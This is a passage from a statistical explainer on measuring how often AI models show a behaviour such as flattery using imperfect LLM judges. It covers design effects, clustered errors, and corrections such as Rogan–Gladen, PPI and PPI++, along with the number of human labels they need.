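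Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. Suppose the items come in groups of k, and let r be the correlation between the recorded verdicts on two items from the same group. The variance of the measured rate is then larger than it would be with independent items by a factor of

design effect = 1 + (k−1)r

Dividing N by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent items that would give an estimate with the same variance. It equals N when r = 0 and the number of groups when r = 1.

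Suppose the 10,000 noisy items consist of 100 templates with 100 items each, and r = 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the 10,000 items count as about 917 independent items. Using 917 for N in the break-even formula gives about 273 clean items, down from 384. The clean set of 300 independent items therefore now has the lower MSE, although the judge's accuracy is unchanged.

Writing more items from the same templates would hardly help. With T templates, the effective sample size cannot exceed T/r, which is 1,000 here, and the 10,000 items already give an effective size of 917. Spreading the same number of items over 1,000 templates would raise the effective size to about 5,260 and the break-even size to 370.

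The result depends heavily on r, and the few available measurements differ widely. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) studied GSM-Symbolic, which produces many variants of each school mathematics problem by changing details in a template. The correlation between problems from the same template was about 0.74. Over repeated draws, the score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when they came from 100 different templates and 9.2 points when they came from only 10. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software projects, the correlation between tasks from the same project was only about 0.04.

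The most extreme case is the test set in *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which has thousands of multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance generated from 118 rules written by engineers. For the 5,180 questions that ask for the right repair, De Silva and colleagues report an average correlation within rules of 0.896 and a design effect of about 40, so the questions are about as informative as 130 independent ones, which is roughly the number of rules. This estimate may be too pessimistic. A design effect of 40 would make confidence intervals about 6 times as wide as the naive ones, but the intervals they computed directly from the scores for each rule were only 3.2 times as wide. Squaring 3.2 gives a design effect of about 10 and an effective size of about 500, still only about a tenth of the number of questions, though the two calculations don't weight the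 rules in the same way.

Applied to 100 templates of 100 items with the judge in the running example, these correlations give:

| Correlation within groups | Design effect | 10,000 items count as | Break-even size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 384 |
| 0.04 (SWE-bench projects) | 5.0 | 2,016 | 330 |
| 0.1 (assumed) | 10.9 | 917 | 273 |
| 0.74 (GSM-Symbolic templates) | 74.3 | 135 | 96 |
| 0.9 (close to DiagnosticIQ rules) | 90.1 | 111 | 82 |

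All three measured values come from tests of ability, scored on whether an answer is correct. Flattery or deception may not be as consistent within a template as arithmetic skill is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same correction for safety tests, whose prompts often come from a modest number of templates and families of paraphrases. With 25 prompts per family and r = 0.1, the effective sample is only about 29% of the nominal one, but that value of r is also an assumption. A researcher with a generated behaviour test should estimate r on that test instead of taking it from a mathematics benchmark.

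Items can be redundant even when no one gave the model a template, so a researcher can't assume they are independent. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compared mathematics problems written by people and by six models. Problems that only asked for a computation made up about 49% of the human problems and 81% of the models'. The models' problems were also more alike in wording and meaning. This similarity doesn't translate directly into a value of r, since two similar questions can still get different responses.

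Once the results are in, a researcher can measure the effect directly. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which needs no assumption about r. It starts from the naive standard error and adds a term for every pair of different items i and j in the same group:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(naive) + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here n is the number of items in the test, sᵢ is the score on item i and s̄ is the average score. The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. If items in a group tend to fall on the same side of the average, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. Miller also reports clustered standard errors 1.88 times the naive ones on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, and 1.10 times on RACE-H, a reading test. The design effect is the square of this ratio, so the 2,500 questions in MGSM carry about as much information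 as 700 independent ones.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a Python library that handles the same problem by resampling whole groups. Resampling becomes unreliable when there are few groups, because the data then contain little evidence of how much groups differ. Qiu found that 95% intervals from resampling whole templates contained the true score 85% of the time with 10 templates. On SWE-bench, the figure was 53% with tasks from two projects and 0% with tasks from one. Qiu got better results by estimating r beforehand, from a pilot or from other models' results, and multiplying the width of the naive interval by the square root of the design effect. For scores based on single attempts, these wider intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time in the designs with few groups.

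None of these methods removes the bias that wrong labels cause. With r = 0.1, a correctly widened interval around the 22% would contain the true 20% about 69% of the time, and only because it is more than three times as wide as the original interval.

The unit of analysis also matters when each prompt has several responses. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports four flagged cases among 328 prompts. The model answered each prompt five times, giving 1,640 responses, but each flagged case is a prompt, so readers can't calculate the share of harmful responses from the count. In one of the four cases, about half of the sampled responses were affected.

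### When squared error is the wrong yardstick

MSE counts one error of six points as much as nine errors of two points. This favours the noisy set, which is nearly always off by about two points, over the clean set, which is often almost right but sometimes far off. In the running example with independent items, the clean set of 300 is closer to the truth in about 60% of repetitions, even though its MSE is higher. Its mean absolute error, the average size of the error without squaring, is also lower, at 1.84 points against 2.00. By that measure, the noisy set beats only clean sets of fewer than about 255 items, instead of 400. So for a researcher with 300 clean items, which set is better depends on how much worse a large error is than a small one, and there is no statistical reason to prefer either answer.

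MSE is also a poor guide for anyone publishing a confidence interval. With 10,000 independent items, the noisy set has the lower MSE, but its interval has only 0.2% coverage. A clean set with a slightly larger typical error and an interval that achieves its stated coverage is usually more useful to a reader.

The most serious objection is that MSE treats overestimates and underestimates alike, which matters when a decision depends on a safety threshold. Suppose a company will release a model only if it measures a flattery rate below 19%, and the true rate is 20%. The judge in the running example gives an estimate of about 22%, so the company would almost never release the model. A more lenient judge that has no false positives but misses 10% of the flattery would give about 18%. Its bias is the same size in the other direction, and its 10,000 items give the same MSE as 386 clean ones, close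 to the original judge's 384. But with this judge, the company would release the model more than 99% of the time. With the clean set of 300, it would do so about 31% of the time if it looked only at the point estimate.

The strict judge also leads to wrong decisions. It measures 19% when the true rate is only 16.5%, so the company would hold back models with true rates between 16.5% and 19% that it meant to release. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful a delay is compared with a bad release.

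Researchers can build this asymmetry into the decision rule. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) treat certification as a hypothesis test whose starting assumption is that the failure rate is at or above the limit. They cap the probability of certifying an unsafe model, for example at 5%, and then look for the method that rejects the fewest safe models. Researchers using an uncorrected noisy set can't guarantee such a cap unless they know that the set biases the estimated failure rate upwards.

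Kaur derives the required strength of evidence from how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, release is justified only when the odds that the model is unsafe are below 1/L. With L = 100 and even starting odds, the evidence has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. If an unsafe model is harmful in 1% of responses and a safe one in 0.5%, that would take 915 independent prompts with no harmful responses.

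## How can a relabelled sample correct the rate?

The judge in the running example overstates the flattery rate by two points on average, however many items it labels. People can't detect this error from the judge's labels alone, but they can measure it by relabelling m items drawn at random from the noisy set, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The remaining items keep the judge's labels. Each relabelled item then has two labels, and the differences between them show how often the judge is wrong and in which direction.

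Suppose people relabel 300 of the 10,000 items and every count comes out exactly as expected:

| | Judge records flattery | Judge records none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People find flattery | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| People find none | 12 | 228 | 240 |
| Total | 66 | 234 | 300 |

People found flattery in 20% of the 300 relabelled items, and the judge found it in 22% of the other 9,700. The 20% figure is already an unbiased estimate of the rate, but it is based on only 300 labels. A correction aims to make it more precise by also using the judge's labels for the other 9,700 items.

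### Solving for the true rate

The oldest correction comes from medical screening. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the necessary adjustment. It takes the straight line that links the measured rate to the true rate, p = (1−Sp) + J·θ, and solves it for θ:

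θ̂ = (p̂ + Sp − 1)/J

The relabelled sample gives a sensitivity of Se = 54/60 = 0.90 and a specificity of Sp = 228/240 = 0.95, so J = Se + Sp − 1 = 0.85. Even if the model never flattered anyone, 5% of the judge's verdicts would be positive. Subtracting that 5% from the measured rate of 22% leaves 17%. Each point of true rate adds only 0.85 points to the measured rate, so the 17% must then be divided by J. The corrected estimate is (0.22 + 0.95 − 1)/0.85 = 0.17/0.85 = 0.20.

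This estimator would be unbiased if the researcher knew Se and Sp exactly. Estimating them introduces a small bias, because the estimator then divides by an uncertain number. The bias is about 0.02 percentage points in the running example, according to an approximation by Lee and colleagues, and shrinks in proportion to 1/m.

### Subtracting the average error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't need the sensitivity or the specificity. The measured rate is the true rate plus the judge's average error, so it is enough to estimate the average error and subtract it. Write h for the share of the relabelled sample in which people find the behaviour, g for the share of the same sample in which the judge records it, and p̂ for the share in which the judge records it among the remaining items. The PPI estimate is

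θ̂ = p̂ − (g − h)

Here g = 66/300 = 0.22 and h = 60/300 = 0.20. The average error is 0.02, and subtracting it from g gives h. Because the relabelled items are a random sample, their average error is an unbiased estimate of the average error in the whole set, whatever causes the mistakes.

A few hundred human labels give a more precise estimate when used to correct the judge's rate than when used alone, because the judge's error varies less from item to item than flattery does. The judge's label minus the human label is 0 on 94% of items, +1 on 4% and −1 on 2%. The variance of this difference is 0.06 − 0.02² = 0.0596, compared with 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 for the human labels.

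### Adding a weight

The PPI formula can also be written as h + (p̂ − g), which starts from the human labels and adjusts for an unrepresentative sample. Suppose the relabelled sample happens to contain 70 flattering responses instead of 60. The judge flags 63 of them and wrongly flags 12 of the other 230, so h is 23.3% and g is 25%. The judge finds flattery in only 22% of the remaining items, which suggests that the relabelled sample contains too much of it. PPI therefore lowers the estimate by the full three-point difference, to 20.3%.

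But a difference of three points in the judge's verdicts doesn't imply a difference of three points in flattery, since the judge makes mistakes. PPI++ therefore multiplies the adjustment by a weight λ:

θ̂ = h + λ(p̂ − g)

For any λ fixed in advance, this estimate is unbiased, because p̂ and g have the same expected value. The weight affects only the variance. If the noisy set is very large, the best weight is

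λ* = J·θ(1−θ)/(p(1−p))

which is 0.85 × 0.16/0.1716 ≈ 0.79 in the running example. This number has a simple meaning. Of the items in which the judge records flattery, 0.18/0.22 or 81.8% really contain it. Of the items in which it records none, 0.02/0.78 or 2.6% do. A positive verdict therefore raises the chance of flattery by 79 percentage points, so each surplus positive verdict in the sample should count as 0.79 of a surplus flattering response. With a noisy set of limited size, the best weight is a little smaller: multiply by the number of items with only cheap labels and divide by the number of all items, which gives 0.77 here. In practice, the researcher estimates λ from the data.

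With the unlucky sample, a weight of 0.79 gives 21.0%, which is further from the truth than PPI's 20.3%. PPI++ has the smaller error on average over many samples, but not in every one.

### Why the standard errors differ

The Rogan–Gladen estimator turns out to have the same form. The sensitivity and specificity come from the same counts as g and h, so g = (1−Sp) + J·h holds exactly in the relabelled sample. Subtracting this from p̂ = (1−Sp) + J·θ̂ and rearranging gives

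θ̂ = h + (p̂ − g)/J

This is PPI++ with a weight of 1/J, or 1.18 here, where J is the estimate from the relabelled sample. For the unlucky sample it gives 19.8%. The methods therefore differ only in how strongly they react to a difference between p̂ and g, and one formula covers all their variances. When the noisy set is very large, p̂ hardly varies and the remaining variance is that of h − λg. The human labels have variance 0.16, the judge's labels have variance 0.1716, and their covariance is J·θ(1−θ) = 0.136. So

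m × variance = 0.16 − 2 × 0.136λ + 0.1716λ²

| Method | Weight λ | m × variance | Standard error, m = 300, very large noisy set | Standard error, 300 of 10,000 relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 0.1600 | 2.31 points | 2.31 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.18 | 0.0775 | 1.61 points | 1.68 points |
| PPI | 1 | 0.0596 | 1.41 points | 1.47 points |
| PPI++ | 0.79 (0.77 for 10,000) | 0.0522 | 1.32 points | 1.36 points |

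All three corrections have a smaller typical error than either the human labels alone or the 10,000 uncorrected noisy items, whose typical error was 2.04 points. With a very large noisy set, PPI++ is as precise as about 920 human labels alone.

Rogan–Gladen is less precise because it uses the human labels only to assess the judge. It does not use the share of relabelled responses that people judged flattering, which is direct evidence about θ. This human share is uncorrelated with the Rogan–Gladen estimate, because their covariance is 0.16 − (1/0.85) × 0.136 = 0. The best way to combine two uncorrelated estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, and PPI++ does exactly this with the best λ. In the running example, it gives 67% of the weight to Rogan–Gladen and 33% to the human share.

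### An interval that carries both uncertainties

A corrected estimate needs a corrected confidence interval. The usual formula covers only the sampling error in p̂, but the estimates of Se and Sp are uncertain too, and with 300 relabelled items they contribute most of the variance. Lee and colleagues use an interval by Lang and Reiczigel for the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Write N′ for the number of items with only cheap labels, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of relabelled items with and without the behaviour. The standard error is then

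SE = (1/J) × √( p(1−p)/N′ + (1−θ)²·Sp(1−Sp)/m₀ + θ²·Se(1−Se)/m₁ )

Before using it, the researcher adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind Se and Sp, and about two of each to the count behind p. This keeps the interval from being too short when a small sample happens to contain no errors. The centre also moves slightly, by

d = 2 × 1.96² × ( θ·Se(1−Se)/m₁ − (1−θ)·Sp(1−Sp)/m₀ )

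and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of θ + d, cut off at 0 and 1.

With 9,700 labels from the judge and the counts in the table above, the adjusted values are p = 0.2201, Sp = 229/242 ≈ 0.946 and Se = 55/62 ≈ 0.887. The three terms under the square root are 0.000018 for the measured rate, 0.000135 for the specificity and 0.000064 for the sensitivity. The standard error is 1.77 points, d is 0.12 points, and the interval runs from 16.6% to 23.5%. This is more than four times as wide as the uncorrected interval of 21.2% to 22.8%, but its centre is corrected for the judge's errors. Labelling thousands more items with the judge would hardly narrow the interval, because the term for the measured rate is already small.

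Lee and colleagues tested the interval by adding a relabelled sample of 200 to the simulation described earlier, with Se = 0.90 and Sp = 0.70. Half the sample had a positive true label and half had a negative one. The corrected interval's coverage stayed close to 95% at all 21 true rates. They also tested it on real votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two anonymous models, using 10% of the votes as the relabelled sample and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. In 95% to 99% of 100 random splits, depending on the model, the interval contained the win rate calculated from all the votes.

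The simulation used one pair of error rates, but Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020) tested the interval more broadly. In *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, they simulated almost a million data sets with sensitivities and specificities between 0.6 and 1. The Lang–Reiczigel interval and a slightly shorter Bayesian interval both had coverage of about 95%, or a little more. Four older intervals, including the one Rogan and Gladen proposed in 1978, had far lower coverage. Three of the four treat the estimated sensitivity and specificity as exact.

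A researcher who can choose how many relabelled items have the behaviour can shorten the interval further. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule from a small pilot sample: m₀/m₁ should be (1/p̂ − 1) × √((1−Sp)/(1−Se)). In the running example the ratio is about 2.5, or 214 items without flattery and 86 with it. For a very large noisy set, this split would give a standard error of 1.60 points, compared with 1.77 for an equal split. But random relabelling already gives 1.61, so the rule gains almost nothing here. Researchers also can't choose items by their true label until people have read them, and finding 86 flattering responses by random search would take about 430 human labels.

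### The case for PPI++

Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen at every true rate and for every imperfect judge that is better than chance. They also prove that, when the labels are yes/no, no well-behaved estimator can have a smaller variance than PPI++ with its best weight. Both results apply to large samples and assume that the relabelled items are a random subset of all the items.

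The first result follows from the common form of the estimators. Their variance is a parabola in λ, with its minimum at the best weight, λ*. This weight can't exceed 1, because it is the difference between two probabilities, possibly reduced a little when the noisy set is limited in size. The Rogan–Gladen weight, 1/J, can't be below 1. PPI's weight is exactly 1, so it is never farther from λ* than the Rogan–Gladen weight is.

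How much this matters depends on the judge. In simulations of 2,000 items with 20 to 200 human labels, Chen and colleagues found that PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI intervals. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. All the corrected intervals had coverage near or above the intended 90%. The best judge in these simulations had Se = Sp = 0.8, so J = 0.6. The judge in the running example is better, and with it the Rogan–Gladen interval is only about 22% wider than the PPI++ interval, which a researcher might accept in return for some other advantage.

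### When the relabelled sample has a different true rate

Lee and colleagues argue that Rogan–Gladen has an advantage when a relabelled sample is reused. Human labels are expensive, so a researcher may collect the sample once and use it for later batches of responses, in which the behaviour may be more or less common. As long as Se and Sp are the same in the relabelled sample and the later batches, Rogan–Gladen stays unbiased, while PPI does not.

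The common form of the estimators gives the size of the problem. If the true rate is θ′ in the relabelled sample and θ in the remaining items, then p̂ − g has an expected value of J(θ − θ′), and

bias = (1 − λJ)(θ′ − θ)

This is zero only when λ = 1/J. The human share alone is off by the whole difference between the samples, PPI by 1 − J times that difference, and PPI++ by more than PPI. In Lee and colleagues' simulation of this problem, the judge had J = 0.6, and the true rate was 50% in the test set but varied from 25% to 75% in the relabelled sample. The formula gives PPI a bias of ten points at either extreme. Rogan–Gladen was unbiased throughout because it ignores the share of flattering responses in the relabelled sample, though this makes it less precise when that share is representative.

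So the two groups do not contradict each other. If people relabel a random sample of the set whose rate is being estimated, the true rates in the sample and the full set can differ only by chance. The unbiasedness of PPI and the variance formulas already allow for that difference, and PPI++ is the better choice in this case. The objection applies to samples that come from elsewhere or were chosen deliberately.

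Even then, Rogan–Gladen is safe only against some kinds of selection. Suppose a researcher wants many examples of both kinds and relabels 150 items that the judge flagged and 150 that it didn't. This changes the apparent sensitivity and specificity, because the judge's misses are mostly hidden among the large number of unflagged items, which are now underrepresented. The apparent Se rises from 0.90 to 0.97 and the apparent Sp falls from 0.95 to 0.84. The expected estimates, for a true rate of 20% and a very large noisy set, are:

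| Composition of the relabelled sample | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Half with flattery, half without, by human verdict | 20.0% | 24.5% | 28.3% |
| Half flagged by the judge, half not | 7.7% | 14.2% | 20.0% |

Here the weight for PPI++ is the difference in the chance of flattery between flagged and unflagged items in the relabelled sample. Selecting items by the judge's verdict doesn't change that difference, so PPI++ still gives the right answer, but Rogan–Gladen gives one far worse than no correction. If the researcher knows each item's chance of selection, they can fix all three methods simply by weighting each relabelled item by the inverse of that chance.

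The assumption that Se and Sp stay the same is also a strong one, because a judge's average specificity depends on the mix of items. Lee and colleagues justify the assumption on the grounds that the same judge labels both sets with the same prompt. In the earlier example, however, specificity fell from 0.95 to 0.932 when the share of long responses rose from half to 80%, which raised the measured rate to 23.4%. If long responses make up half of the relabelled sample but 80% of a later batch, and the true rate is 20% in both, Rogan–Gladen gives 21.7%, PPI 21.4% and PPI++ 21.1%. The ranking of the three methods has reversed because a larger weight passes on more of the unexpected change in the judge's verdicts.

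A batch with a different flattery rate is likely to differ in other ways too, such as topic or length, and these can change the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring the error rates separately for, say, short and long responses, correcting each group and combining the results. That requires enough human labels in every group. Relabelling a random sample of each new batch is safer if the budget allows, because it avoids assuming that earlier error rates still apply.

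### When correcting makes the estimate worse

The common form also tells a researcher when a correction is worse than ignoring the judge and using the human labels alone. Since the variance is a parabola in λ, any weight above twice the best one gives a larger variance than a weight of zero. In the running example twice the best weight is 1.58, and PPI and Rogan–Gladen are both comfortably below it. For a poor judge they may not be. The PersistBench judge of sycophancy, with Se ≈ 0.81, Sp ≈ 0.74 and J ≈ 0.54, would have a best weight of only 0.37 at a true rate of 20%. With 300 relabelled items and a very large noisy set, the standard errors would be:

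| Method | Judge in the running example | PersistBench judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.31 points | 2.31 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.61 points | 4.59 points |
| PPI | 1.41 points | 2.71 points |
| PPI++ | 1.32 points | 2.06 points |

With the weaker judge, the Rogan–Gladen estimate has nearly twice the standard error of the average of the 300 human labels. It is still far better than the uncorrected rate, which would be about 17 points too high, but a researcher who already has the human labels would do better to average them. PPI++ is the only method that still improves on that average, and the gain is small.

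As J approaches zero, the Rogan–Gladen estimator divides by a number close to zero and its variance grows without limit. At J = 0 it is undefined. PPI++ degrades more gently because its best weight falls to zero along with J, which turns the estimate into the human share. With a small relabelled sample, the estimated weight will differ somewhat from the best one, so the estimate will only approximate the human share.

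Real judges are often in this range. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predict which of two models' answers people had preferred on Chatbot Arena, and found values of J between 0.14 and 0.46. For each pair of models, they used 10% of the 414 to 494 human votes as the relabelled sample. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. They did not compare these with an interval from the human votes alone. By the usual formula, 41 to 49 votes give a width of 23 to 26 points, so even the best correction may have added nothing with judges this weak.

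Rogan–Gladen beats human labels alone only if the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones is above one half. With symmetric errors and a true rate of 50%, J must be above 0.71. Lee and colleagues checked seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons involving the model Alpaca-13B, and none met this condition at any true rate, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another test of human preferences, GPT-4.1-mini did meet it. J depends on the task as well as the judge, so a researcher can't take it from another study.

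A corrected rate can even have a larger typical error than the uncorrected rate if the relabelled sample is small and the original bias is modest. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) contains a medical example, though it is meant to illustrate the calculation, not to warn about this problem. Of 225 pregnant participants in an East African health study, 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate validation study had found a sensitivity of 208/221 ≈ 0.94 and a specificity of 31/32 ≈ 0.97. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. If the true rate were 2.4%, the uncorrected rate would have a typical error of about 3.3 points, including bias. The correction is so uncertain because the specificity was estimated from only 32 people, with one false positive, and a second would have made the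 corrected estimate negative.

Correction can also make comparisons between models less accurate. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as a judge on Chatbot Arena. With 10% of the votes relabelled, the uncorrected win rates put six models in exactly the right order in 86% of splits, but the corrected ones did so in only 46%. The judge's ranking was already nearly right, so the correction mostly added noise. With 40% relabelled, the correction raised the share of splits with the right order from 61% to 75%.

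A researcher shouldn't simply replace estimates below 0 or above 1 with 0 or 1. They arise when the measured rate is lower than the estimated false-alarm rate or higher than the estimated sensitivity. Chance alone produced them in 4% of the data sets that Flor and colleagues simulated. In practice, they can also arise because the sensitivity and specificity come from a population unlike the one under study, in which case Flor and colleagues recommend leaving the rate uncorrected until the reason is clear. A Bayesian estimate always stays between 0 and 1, and it was slightly more accurate in their simulations. But it depends on the same sensitivity and specificity, and when these don't fit the population under study, the researcher no longer sees an impossible value as a warning.

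### Putting bounds on the judge's error rates

When human labels are scarce, another option is to set bounds on the estimated error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates θ, the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate (1 − Sp) together by maximum likelihood. The estimates are the three values that make the observed labels most probable, including both the pairs of labels in the relabelled sample and the single labels in the rest. Without further restrictions, this is as precise as PPI++ in large samples. The paper's method also requires the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate to lie within set bounds.

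In the running example, with 300 human labels and 9,700 judge labels, knowing the judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly would cut the standard error from 1.36 points to 0.48. Wrong values cause a bias that more data will not remove. Shen and colleagues derive its size for the simplest case, in which the researcher fixes both error rates at single values. Assuming a specificity of 0.94 when it is really 0.95 would make the estimate about 0.9 points too low. The typical error would then be 1.0 points, still better than PPI++. If the assumed specificity were off by two points, the typical error would be about 1.9 points, worse than PPI++. The two methods have the same typical error when the assumed specificity is off by about 1.4 points, roughly the standard error of a specificity measured on 240 items. Outside knowledge of the judge is therefore useful only if it is more accurate than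 what the relabelled sample already provides. The same error in sensitivity would cause a quarter as much bias here, because flattering responses are a quarter as common as the others.

Such knowledge is rare, so Shen and colleagues take their bounds from the relabelled sample itself. They use intervals that have a 75% probability of containing each error rate, so the bounds tighten as human labels are added. Compared with PPI++ and similar methods, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% in a test on toxic comments and by a similar amount in one on unsafe responses from the model Alpaca-7B. A 9% reduction is about what 10% more human labels would achieve. Dividing the items into groups by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately reduced the error further, by up to about 23% on the toxic comments and over 30% on the unsafe responses when human labels were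 few.

These gains come with a small bias, and the theory doesn't yet fully explain them. The bounds and the likelihood use the same human labels, and the proofs cover only error rates fixed at single values, which Shen and colleagues list among the limitations. The method looks promising for getting the most accurate single estimate from a very small relabelled sample. PPI++ remains easier to defend when the result needs a confidence interval.

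## How many human labels does the correction need?

Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the flattery rate to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. If people do all the judging and the true rate is 20%, that takes 1.96² × 0.16/0.02², or about 1,540 human labels. With PPI++ and the judge in the running example, about 500 are enough. The reduction depends on how strongly the judge's labels correlate with the human ones.

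### The sample-efficiency factor

For a very large noisy set, the variance of an estimate with weight λ is given by

m × variance = θ(1−θ) − 2λ·Jθ(1−θ) + λ²·p(1−p)

Inserting the best weight, λ* = Jθ(1−θ)/(p(1−p)), and collecting terms gives

m × variance = θ(1−θ) × (1 − ρ²), where ρ² = J²θ(1−θ)/(p(1−p))

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation between the human label and the judge's label on the same item. It is 1 if the two always match and 0 if the judge's label carries no information. With human labels alone, m × variance is θ(1−θ), so m human labels combined with the judge's labels give as precise an estimate as m/(1−ρ²) human labels alone. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) call the multiplier 1/(1−ρ²) the sample-efficiency factor in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*.

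In the running example, ρ² = 0.7225 × 0.16/0.1716 ≈ 0.67, and the factor is 1/0.326 ≈ 3.1. The table shows the factor for other correlations at a true rate of 20%.

| ρ² | Sample-efficiency factor | Human labels for ±2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,537 |
| 0.20 (PersistBench judge) | 1.25 | 1,226 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 768 |
| 0.67 (running example) | 3.1 | 501 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 154 |

The share of human labels saved is ρ². *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives this rule of thumb for planning studies, along with an R package, pppower, that does the calculation for a noisy set of a given size. The rule also works for hypothesis tests. To show that a flattery rate of 20% is below a limit of 25%, with 80% power and a one-sided 5% test, a researcher would need about 400 human labels without the judge or about 130 with it.

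More judge labels can't raise the factor above 1/(1−ρ²), and a limited noisy set lowers it. With N items in the noisy set, m of them relabelled, the variance is

θ(1−θ) × [(1−ρ²)/m + ρ²/N]

With N = 10,000, an interval of ±2 points takes about 560 human labels instead of 500.

These savings also require the best weight. Plain PPI can do worse than human labels alone, as it did in two examples from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). In an analysis of deforestation, a deliberately weak prediction model raised the number of human labels needed to reject a null hypothesis from 35 to 40. In an analysis of proteins with only 1,000 unlabelled items, the number rose from 652 to 869.

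### Why a judge weaker than the model saves at most half

Dorner and colleagues studied how many human labels any correction could save when the model under test is newer and better than the judge. They prove that no unbiased estimator can have a lower variance than PPI++ with its best weight, which Chen and colleagues also showed for large samples. They also prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model, ρ² is at most one half, so the factor is at most 2. A researcher who would need 1,000 human labels without the judge will still need at least 500 with it, however many items the judge labels.

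Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are right on 85% of them. Both figures include the correct answers that the judge passes. The 90% also includes the correct answers it fails, while the 85% also includes the wrong answers it fails. Since 85 is less than 90, the judge fails fewer wrong answers than correct ones, so an answer it fails is more likely to be right than wrong.

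The chance that an answer is correct is therefore at most 1 after a pass and at least one half after a fail, so the two chances differ by at most one half. That difference is the best weight λ*. Since ρ² = J × λ*, and J can't exceed 1, ρ² can't exceed one half.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The human-labelled items are a random sample, and so are the items that only the judge labels.
- Both kinds of label are yes/no.
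- The estimator is unbiased and uses only the labels, not the content of the prompts.
- The judge agrees with the truth on at least half of the items, but no more often than the model gets a good score.

The last condition is reasonable to assume when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. A judge that has to solve a mathematics problem to grade it is unlikely to be right more often than a model that is better at mathematics. The condition is less reasonable for flattery, because a judge much weaker than the model under test may still recognise flattery easily.

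For a behaviour rate below 50%, the condition means that the judge mislabels at least as many items as show the behaviour. In the running example it mislabels 6% of items, while 20% contain flattery, so the limit of 2 doesn't apply. Dorner and colleagues also give a more general limit. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε no greater than 1, the factor is at most 2/ε. Here ε = 0.06/0.20 = 0.3, so the limit is 6.7, well above the actual factor of 3.1. With the same judge, the limit of 2 would apply if the true rate were below about 5%.

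### What the experiments found

Dorner and colleagues calculated the highest possible factor on two real tests. On MMLU, the judge's label recorded whether the evaluated model's answer matched the judge's own answer instead of the official key. The factor stayed below 2, often far below, except when flagship models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. It was below 2 even when GPT-4 judged Llama-3-70B, a weaker model to which the theorem does not apply. On MT-Bench, where experts chose the better of two chatbot answers and GPT-4 predicted their choices, the factor came close to 2 for some models but never reached it.

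A judge that reports probabilities gives more information than one that answers yes or no. When Dorner and colleagues used the probability that Llama-3.1-405B gave each multiple-choice answer, the factor rose for every model they tested. It still stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, but slightly exceeded 2 for Llama-3-70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge. These models are now old, but the theorem depends on how the judge compares with the model under test, so better judges won't raise the limit if the models under test improve just as quickly.

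Dorner and colleagues list some exceptions. The factor can exceed 2 if judging is much easier than the task, if there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge, or if the model under test is a weak one chosen because it is cheap. Dividing the items into groups might also help, though in their experiments it rarely gave a factor above 2 compared with dividing human-only samples in the same way. The theorem also applies to people, so if crowdworkers are less accurate than the model they assess, their labels are much less useful than experts' labels.

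Savings in machine translation are smaller still. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) measured how many human ratings automatic metrics could save when comparing two translation systems. The share saved is again the square of a correlation, here between the two systems' difference in human score and their difference in metric score on the same sentence. On four datasets, the best metric saved between 9% and 19% of the ratings, or factors of 1.10 to 1.23. BLEU, an old metric that counts words and phrases shared with a reference translation, saved less than 1.5%.

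Comparing two systems is a harder test for a metric than estimating one system's average score. On the English–German data, the metric that saved 15.5% of ratings in comparisons had an average correlation of 0.54 with human scores within a single system, so it would save about 0.54², or 29%, of the ratings needed to estimate one system's average.

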